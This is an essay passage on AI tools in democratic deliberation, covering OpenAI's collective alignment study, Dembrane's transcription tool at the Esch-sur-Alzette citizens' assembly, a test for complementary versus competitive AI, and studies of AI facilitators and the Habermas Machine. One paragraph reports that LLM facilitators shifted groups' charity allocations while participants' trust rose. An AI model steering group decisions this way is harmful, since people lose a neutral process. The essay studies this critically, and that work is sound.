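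In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI reported the results of a study of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by following the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

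The 80% agreement is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its ranking model applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec itself.

OpenAI tried both an automated method and one led by a researcher to turn disagreements into proposed changes. Its staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. This is a clear case of L1, because public input led to changes in the Spec while OpenAI kept full discretion over which ones. To reach L2, OpenAI would have needed to set its grounds for a veto in advance.

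The 2025 study covered a wider range of countries than Common Ground, produced far more specific output and had an effect, but it lacked deliberation. Participants judged the answers individually, and nobody had to hear from a person who had ranked them differently. OpenAI concedes that people didn't weigh one principle against another, that better methods would allow more time for deliberation, and that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also concedes that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

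*Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in. OpenAI reorganised the Spec again in October 2026 because, it said, more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That reason doesn't depend on anything the public asked for, so it isn't evidence that public input shaped the revision. An account like the one from 2025, which traces particular changes to what participants said, would be better evidence.

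Common Ground has no documented link to the behaviour of any OpenAI model. The grant team members whom Moats and Ganguly could see taking part in OpenAI's later work came from the Case Law and Collective Dialogues teams. The 2025 study resembles the Case Law approach, since both asked people to judge possible answers to particular requests. Dembrane applied its methods to subjects other than AI.

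## Deciding which parts of a deliberation to give to AI: Theuns's work since 2023

Common Ground used AI to run conversations between strangers online. Dembrane's later tool has a more limited role. It records, transcribes and analyses what people say when they meet in person.

Dembrane had five full-time employees and one part-timer when Bram Delisse described the tool to IO+ in October 2024. The tool combined embedding, clustering and transformer models. An embedding model converts each passage of speech into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then groups passages with similar lists, and a transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, can describe what each group has in common. For example, if residents at six tables discussed a park, complaints about broken lamps and about walking home after dark could end up in the same group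 even if they shared hardly any words. An official could then read them together without going through six transcripts.

Delisse said the tool built its insights only from actual quotes: "it's not the AI talking; it's the community talking." A reader can easily catch an invented quote by checking the transcript. But ten real quotes from a long evening can still give the wrong impression of it, depending on which ones the software picks.

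The company's other safeguard is not tracking who said what, which makes such a mistake harder to spot. If a request for more police appears in five quotes, a reader can't tell whether five people wanted this or one person asked five times. The tool is better for finding out what people raised than for counting how many agreed. Neither safeguard controls what people in power do with the results, which was the danger Delisse saw. A council could use the same analysis to improve a plan or to prepare answers to the plan's critics.

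### The citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette

Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg's second-largest city, held its first citizens' assembly between March and June 2026. The firm that designed and facilitated the process also produced the final report (Anton and Thielen, 2026, in *Esch Citizens Assembly*). The city invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over, and 551 registered. The organisers chose 40 of them to reflect the city's mix of age, gender, nationality, education, neighbourhood and length of residence. The members met seven times, including five full working days, to recommend how Esch should rethink its public spaces to strengthen community life.

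The assembly worked in seven languages. The facilitators first planned to mix languages at each table and have people interpret for one another. According to DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* (2026), this slowed the conversation and made some members hesitant to speak. After the first session, the facilitators grouped people by language instead. Members could talk freely at their own table, but many could no longer follow the discussions at other tables.

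Each facilitator opened Dembrane's tool on a phone by scanning a QR code and put the phone in the middle of the table. The tool transcribed the discussion without identifying the speakers, and members could pause the recording to speak off the record. Afterwards, members and facilitators used a function called "verify" to review and correct the tool's analysis together. The tool then translated the analysis for the full assembly, so one facilitator who spoke no French could read in English what the French-speaking tables had discussed.

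The recommendations came mainly from members' worksheets, cards, presentations and final deliberation. Anton and Thielen describe the digital analysis as an additional way to check patterns and compare results. Their team also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to structure documents and help with drafting, and reviewed everything the AI tools produced. Help with drafting deserves more scrutiny than transcription, because the wording of a recommendation determines what the city has to respond to. City officials commented on whether the drafts were feasible but had no veto. The members had the final say on the wording, revising the drafts after the officials' comments and then voting on them.

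The facilitators told DemocracyNext that technology had helped them significantly. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, helped to design this one and published its account before the assembly had finished, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence. The University of Luxembourg is responsible for one. Dembrane's co-founder Evelien Nieuwenburg worked alongside the lead facilitator to check that every table was connected properly, so another town might find the tool harder to use without her.

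Anton and Thielen report that members repeatedly asked for participation to be "meaningful, not symbolic". The assembly handed over its recommendations in public, so residents can compare them with what the city does, which a private analysis of the transcripts would not have let them do.

### A test for AI tools

In July 2026, two weeks after the date on the Esch report, Theuns, Chwalisz and two co-authors published *Deliberative Muscles & AI*. They argue that an assembly's recommendations are only part of its value, because members also practise abilities that they need as citizens and that, like muscles, weaken without use.

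They propose a test for AI tools that comes from the complexity scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if people keep the underlying ability once the tool is gone, and competitive if it leaves that ability weaker. An abacus is complementary because someone who has learned arithmetic on one can still calculate without it. The same tool can have both effects. A calculator, for example, may weaken mental arithmetic while letting people attempt harder mathematics.

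Chwalisz and colleagues then sort automation into three classes by what it costs the people taking part.

| Class of automation | Example | What participants lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly free | Transcribing or translating a discussion | No deliberative work that they would have learned from |
| Costly, but sometimes worth it | Writing a first summary for the group to question | Some practice, in exchange for speed or reach |
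| Self-defeating | Taking over the facilitation, or the work of making sense of the discussion | The activity that made it a deliberation |

A phone on the table has little effect on people's abilities, but it may make them more guarded, which is presumably why Esch had a pause button. Decisions are harder for tools that do some of the thinking. Chwalisz and colleagues ask what to do about a tool that produces a measurably better recommendation that participants understand but could not have produced themselves, and they don't believe there is a single answer.

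They apply the test to seven abilities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Collaboration and facilitation matter most for judging Theuns's own work, because Dembrane's current tool assists with collaboration and Common Ground automated facilitation.

### Who makes sense of the conversation

Chwalisz and colleagues use "collaboration" to mean moving from individual reasoning to a judgement that the group shares and regards as its own. After a discussion, somebody has to sort the ideas, name the themes and work out the group's position. This typically takes many hours, and minority views can be overlooked.

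A language model can sort ideas into themes in minutes, but Chwalisz and colleagues count it as competitive to give a model the transcripts and then present its summary to the group as "what you said". One facilitator told them that this sorting "is the heart of the process". Others had noticed participants' energy drop when AI took over. Zakia Elvang of the organisation We Do Democracy described the effect as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and what they had produced.

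The paper's example of a better approach is Esch, where members received a summary to revise. The software turned a transcript into a summary there, much as it did in the bad example, but people then checked it, so much depends on how seriously they did so. At the end of a full day, tired members may well accept a summary that is roughly right. An organiser could test this by counting how often groups change anything, or by asking one table to write its own summary before seeing the software's.

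Dembrane is also trying out a display that people can explore instead of reading a report. The software treats each argument as a point, places similar arguments close together and draws a minimal spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points. Unusual arguments end up at the edges, and arguments that combine several topics end up in the middle. The tree leaves more of the interpretation to participants than a summary does. It shows only how similar the arguments are, so an argument at the edge may still be the best one.

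Theuns runs Dembrane, the company that makes these tools, and the paper discloses his role there. It presents all of the tools as complementary. It also cites a Dembrane function called Explore, which uses a language model to put challenging questions to people, as a possible aid to imagination. These examples illustrate the idea, but a buyer would need other evidence that the products work.

### Replacing the facilitator

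A good facilitator keeps time, draws out quiet people, notices who holds power over whom and knows when to let a silence continue. Too few people can do this to meet demand, so an AI facilitator is an obvious thing to build. Chwalisz and colleagues class AI facilitation as competitive.

They argue partly that software facilitates badly. They criticise Stanford's platform for giving everyone the same speaking time and cutting them off when it runs out, although one person may need longer to tell a painful story and another may prefer to listen until the end. They also ask how an AI would handle someone bursting into tears, which they say happens fairly often. Better software might answer these objections, but it wouldn't resolve their deeper concern. They want more citizens to learn how to facilitate, and people don't learn it by having a machine do it for them.

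By the same reasoning, a human facilitator who does all the work can also leave a group no better at running its own discussions. Chwalisz and colleagues think the best facilitators gradually withdraw as the group learns. They therefore favour AI that drafts a conversation guide, takes notes or privately tells a novice facilitator which participants haven't spoken yet. They also list the Stanford platform's private prompts to quiet participants among the useful features, so they object to only some of the platform's functions.

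Neither Theuns nor his co-authors apply this test to Common Ground. By this test, the project is competitive, because language models moderated the calls and no human facilitator was present. Theuns may have changed his mind since 2023, but the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. OpenAI's budget couldn't cover a trained facilitator for every group of three or four, so the AI replaced few human facilitators. Most participants had probably never facilitated anything either, so at worst an evening with an AI facilitator deprived them of a chance to practise, rather than weakening a skill they already had.

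This exposes a gap in the test, because Krakauer's definition covers the decline of an ability, while much of the paper's case against AI facilitators is about an ability that people never get to develop. The fair comparison for Common Ground is therefore a group that runs its own call with the help of a few private prompts. Such a group would have cost no more in facilitators' wages, and its participants would have had some practice in running a call.

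*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives a more immediate reason for caution. Groups of three discussed by text, for five minutes at a time, how to divide real donations, worth $7,200 in total, between charities. The larger of two studies, with 675 people, compared two styles of AI facilitator with no facilitator. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having it. Their main reason was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation.

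The facilitators also changed how the money was divided, shifting some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions. A five-minute text discussion about charities differs greatly from a video call about ChatGPT, but the Common Ground team's impression that people had a good time still can't show that the facilitator was neutral. Neutrality would matter even more if an AI company's own model facilitated a discussion about how that company's models should behave.

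### The case for an AI mediator

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the drafts that do best in this simulated election. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in response.

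Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Afterwards, they often changed their views and moved closer together. The researchers found the same in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground* puts the preference for the machine at 56%, only modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference, though the machine also works in seconds.

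Chwalisz and colleagues say one would be "hard-pressed to call it deliberation at all", because the participants never deal with each other directly. This seems too strong. Participants have to put their reasons into words, read a statement that takes account of opposing views and explain what is wrong with it. That exercises self-reflection and reasoning, two of the paper's seven abilities. They do miss the experience of listening to someone who disagrees and having to answer them.

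The system's developers defended AI mediation in 2025 mainly on grounds of scale. A human mediator can compete with the machine in a group of five but can't combine a thousand opinions. The developers suggest dividing a thousand residents into a hundred groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then merging the statements in stages. They accept that people may build less trust and empathy this way than face to face, but point out that a decision can affect far more people than took part in the discussion. Chwalisz and colleagues want more assemblies and more trained citizens, which would also widen participation, but much more slowly.

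MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood its design and thought it was objective. If so, their preference for it could weaken once they learned that its developers had to choose how to tune the model and combine the rankings.

Other researchers would give AI even more of the deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that a faster mediator doesn't save participants any time, since they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Chwalisz and colleagues object that this removes the chance to exercise any of the seven abilities. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) takes a position between the two, supporting the use of AI at every stage,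 from collecting opinions to summarising them, provided that people argue and reach conclusions themselves.

### What people want, and what happens to their abilities

The Collective Intelligence Project put these choices to 1,103 people in 69 countries. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to. Just 9.5% would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place.

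The answers on mediation were more mixed. Of the respondents, 38.0% said AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, but only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on that common ground. Respondents would apparently accept something like the Habermas Machine to aid discussion but not to replace a decision. The sample came from an online research panel, and 67% of it was under 35, so a town with many older residents should ask them separately.

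People's preferences also don't show how a tool affects their abilities. In the same survey, 30.6% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments, a use that Chwalisz and colleagues regard as competitive. People might like such a tool but argue less well after relying on it.

Krakauer's test is to take the tool away and observe what people can do. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they have to "reason deductively" about the likely effect of many of these technologies because researchers haven't tested them this way. They cite one experiment in which people used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks and then did worse without it. That is a reason to worry about reasoning, but it provides little evidence about listening or facilitating.

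Researchers have since tested one of the tools that the paper recommends, the AI Reflector. This chatbot asks people about their own views before a discussion, without telling them what to think. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes with the chatbot, to answer similar questions in writing on their own, or to watch an unrelated video. Groups of three then discussed a policy by text without the chatbot. Discussions were better in the chatbot groups, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video groups and 0.27 compared with the writing groups. The first figure means that a randomly chosen chatbot group would have a better discussion than a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. The benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed.

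The researchers used the same language model to run the chatbot and score the discussions, which is a weakness, though they checked the scores against another model and a sample of human ratings. The result suggests a different design for Common Ground, in which each participant would prepare with an AI and then talk to the others without one.

But the session took about half an hour, so the experiment can't show whether any improvement in participants' deliberation lasted longer than that. Chwalisz and colleagues call for studies that follow participants over time. To test AI facilitation this way, researchers could randomly assign each group an AI facilitator, a trained human one, or private prompts for running its own discussion. A few months later, they could bring everyone back for a new discussion without help and compare how well each group deliberated.
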